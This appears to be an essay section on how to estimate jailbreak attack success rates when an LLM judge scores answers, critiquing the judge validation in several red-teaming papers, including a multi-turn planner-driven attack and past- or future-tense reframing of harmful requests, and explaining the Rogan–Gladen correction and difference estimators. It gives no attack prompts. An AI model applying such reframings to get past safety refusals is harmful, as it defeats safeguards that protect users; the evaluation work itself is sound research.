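*ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde et al., 2026) presents a multi-turn attack in which one model plans the conversation and a judge scores every answer as no violation, a violation or a severe violation. Two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 300 conversations, of which 279 were usable. Their agreement on whether there was any violation had a kappa of 0.73, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

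On these labels, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had an F1 of 86%, compared with 66% for GPT-4o-mini and 62% for Qwen3-8B. Rahman and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-20B using the same sample on which they report its score, which usually inflates the score of the chosen model. Its lead of 20 points over the next judge is too large for this to have mattered much.

The choice of judge clearly did matter, since a team that had settled on GPT-4o-mini without checking would have had a much worse judge. The paper also gives the full table of verdicts:

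| | Humans: violation | Humans: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 104 | 15 |
| Judge: no violation | 18 | 142 |

Sensitivity is 104/122, or 85%, and specificity is 142/157, or 90%. The judge's kappa works out to 0.76. The paper's appendix gives 0.73 for the judge, but that is the figure for the two annotators. These results are respectable, but they pool all eight pairings. With about 35 labels per pairing, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference in the judge's accuracy between two pairings only if the gap were as large as 90% versus about 63%.

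*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested three models on 60 harmful requests in English and Hausa, with each request set in the past, the present, the future or a mixture of times. This made 24 conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, and two experts labelled 270 of them.

Said and Sani report a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but they divide the 26 missed harmful answers and the ten false alarms by all 270 answers instead of by the number of harmful and harmless answers, respectively. The published precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 answers were harmful and 75 harmless, so both rates are about 13% (26/195 and 10/75).

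By the correct figures, the judge flagged roughly one in eight harmless answers, although Said and Sani say that it is "rarely too strict". The study compares Hausa with English and past with future wordings, but 11 labels per condition are too few to show whether the judge was equally good across these conditions.

They did look for one difference between target models, using GPT-4o to grade 150 of the answers as well in case Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Gemini 3 Pro, a model from the same company. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers safe and GPT-4o rated 18% safe, while the two judges gave the same rate for Claude. If the 150 answers were split evenly between the three models, this gap is four answers out of 50. Even if all four changed verdicts went the same way, chance would produce a gap that one-sided about one time in eight.

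To get hard cases, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, labelled answers only where their judge had rated two models differently. They agreed with the judge on 91% of 80 answers to harmful requests and 79% of 104 answers to harmless requests, where the judge had to spot unnecessary refusals. They calculated kappas of 0.82 and 0.58, taking chance agreement as 50%. The 50% figure is correct if they labelled both models' answers to each prompt, because the judge's verdicts are then evenly split.

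A sample like this is useful for checking whether a reported difference between two models is real. It can't give the judge's error rates in ordinary use, because it leaves out every prompt on which the judge gave both models the same verdict. If the judge misses harmful answers from both models to the same prompt, the sample will never include them. The 9% disagreement can't be the judge's ordinary false alarm rate, because one of the trained models had an ASR of only 2.9%, and a judge that flagged 9% of harmless answers would have given an ASR of at least 9%.

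### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If we know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, we can turn the formula for its reported ASR around and solve for the true rate:

true ASR = (reported ASR + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Unlike multiplying by precision, it accounts for missed harmful answers as well as false alarms and allows the base rate to change.

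Suppose a judge flags 30% of the answers to a new attack. If it has the sensitivity of 0.974 and specificity of 0.84 that the HarmBench classifier had on its own validation set, the attack's true success rate is (0.30 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.974 + 0.84 − 1), or about 17%. With the same sensitivity but a specificity of only 0.75 on the new attack, the true rate is about 7%, and at 0.70 it is zero. Near the validation values, a one-point error in specificity changes the estimate by about one point, while a one-point error in sensitivity changes it by only 0.2 points.

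So the correction is only as good as the match between the answers that supplied the error rates and the answers being corrected. The HarmBench classifier now has error rates from three human-labelled sets, and they lead to very different corrections of the same 30%:

| Source of the error rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 87% | 73% | 5% |
| HarmBench validation set | 97% | 84% | 17% |
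| SORRY-Bench | 48.5% | 97% | 60% |

The JailbreakBench specificity is probably too low for this purpose, because a third of those examples are harmless requests. Even without it, the other two rows give a range from 17% to 60%. Correcting with borrowed error rates produces a precise-looking number that may be further from the truth than the raw one.

Rahman and colleagues apply the same formula without naming it. They round the judge's error rates up to 12% false alarms and 15% misses, and correct their attack's average success rate of 0.706:

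(0.706 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.15) = 0.586 / 0.73 = 0.80

By the paper's own figures, the judge understated the success rate by about ten points. The paper nevertheless reports the result as 0.70 and concludes that judge errors hardly affect the success rate.

The corrected 0.80 isn't reliable either. An attack counts as successful only if the judge finds a severe violation, but the table of verdicts combines mild and severe ones. A proper correction requires the judge's error rates in separating severe violations from everything else, and the annotators never settled their disagreements about severity. Success is also counted per request, not per verdict. The attack can make three attempts of up to eight turns on each request, and it succeeds as soon as one turn is judged severe, so false alarms can add up over as many as 24 verdicts.

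They also give a margin of error of 2.5 points, which is smaller than their attack's 3.4-point lead over its closest rival, X-Teaming. The margin looks too small. The labelled sample has only 122 violations, so uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity alone gives the corrected rate a margin of about seven points either way.

Some of that uncertainty cancels when two attacks share a judge, but only if the judge is equally accurate on both. If it caught 85% of violations under X-Teaming and 89% under ATTCK-R, two equally successful attacks would appear to differ by about this much. The two attacks may also have had different judges. Rahman and colleagues write that every method used one judge configuration, but in their implementation notes X-Teaming keeps its own GPT-4o verifier, and the scores are converted to their scale.

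Correcting Said and Sani's results shows another problem with using a single pair of error rates. They describe their success rates as lower bounds, because the judge missed more harmful answers than it wrongly flagged harmless ones. That is right for the overall rate, which the correction raises from 64.8% to about 70%. But with both error rates at 13%, the judge overstates any success rate below 50%. Claude's 23% on Hausa requests set in the future would fall to about 14%. Gemini 3 Pro's 91.7% on English requests set in the past would rise to an impossible 107%. With 60 answers per condition, that could be chance. The judge could also be better than average at recognising harm in those answers, but eleven labels are too few to tell which explanation is right.

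### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Once people have labelled a random sample of answers from the new combination of attack and target model, researchers don't need to borrow the judge's error rates from other combinations. In an invented example, an attack produces 1,000 answers from one model and the judge flags 150 of them. People then label 100 randomly chosen flagged answers and 100 randomly chosen passed ones.

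| | Answers in the cell | Labelled | Harmful among the labelled | Harmful in the cell (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Passed | 850 | 100 | 4 | 34 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 64 | 124 |

Each labelled answer that the judge flagged represents 1.5 answers, and each one it passed represents 8.5. The estimated success rate is 12.4%, compared with the judge's 15%. Sensitivity is 90/124, or 73%, and specificity is 816/876, or 93%. Without the weights, sensitivity would be 60/64, or 94%, which would wrongly suggest that the judge missed almost no successful attacks.

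Putting the weighted error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 12.4% again, as it always does when the rates come from the same cell. The formula therefore adds information only when the error rates come from a different cell. Using another cell's rates is reasonable when the two cells are very similar, such as two versions of one model under the same attack, and risky otherwise.

A closely related method starts with the percentage of all answers that the judge flags as harmful, then adds the human rate minus the judge's rate on a random sample. If the judge flags 30% of 10,000 answers, and on 200 randomly chosen ones it flags 29% while people call 17% harmful, the estimate is 30 + (17 − 29), or 18%. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and in machine learning it is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference.

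Both calculations remain valid if the judge is bad at the new attack, but the estimate becomes less precise. In the example with 1,000 answers, the 95% margin is about 3.6 points either way. Without the judge, the same precision would take about 330 human labels on a random sample, so using the judge saves about 130 labels. The saving shrinks as the judge's verdicts correlate less with the human labels, and with a poor enough judge the difference method can be less precise than using the human labels alone.

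Researchers usually need to label more of the passed answers than they expect. Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from the four harmful answers that people found among the 100 passed answers they labeled, because each one stands for 8.5 answers. Even if people had found no harmful answers in that sample, the cell could still contain about 25 that the judge missed.

These methods need the labelled answers to be drawn at random, with known probabilities, from the answers being scored. Unlike the borrowed correction, they don't need the judge's error rates to stay the same from one attack to the next. The correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so the judge needs to have the same error rates on the labelled answers as on the answers being corrected, although the base rate can differ.

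All the methods treat the human labels as the truth, so none can correct for false answers that the annotators also believed.

The weighting also has to be per request when an attack draws many answers to each request, because the success rate is then counted per request. If the judge found no successful attack among the answers to a request, there may be thousands of them, too many for people to check. For such attacks, it's more honest to report the human-confirmed successes as a lower bound than to correct the judge's figure.
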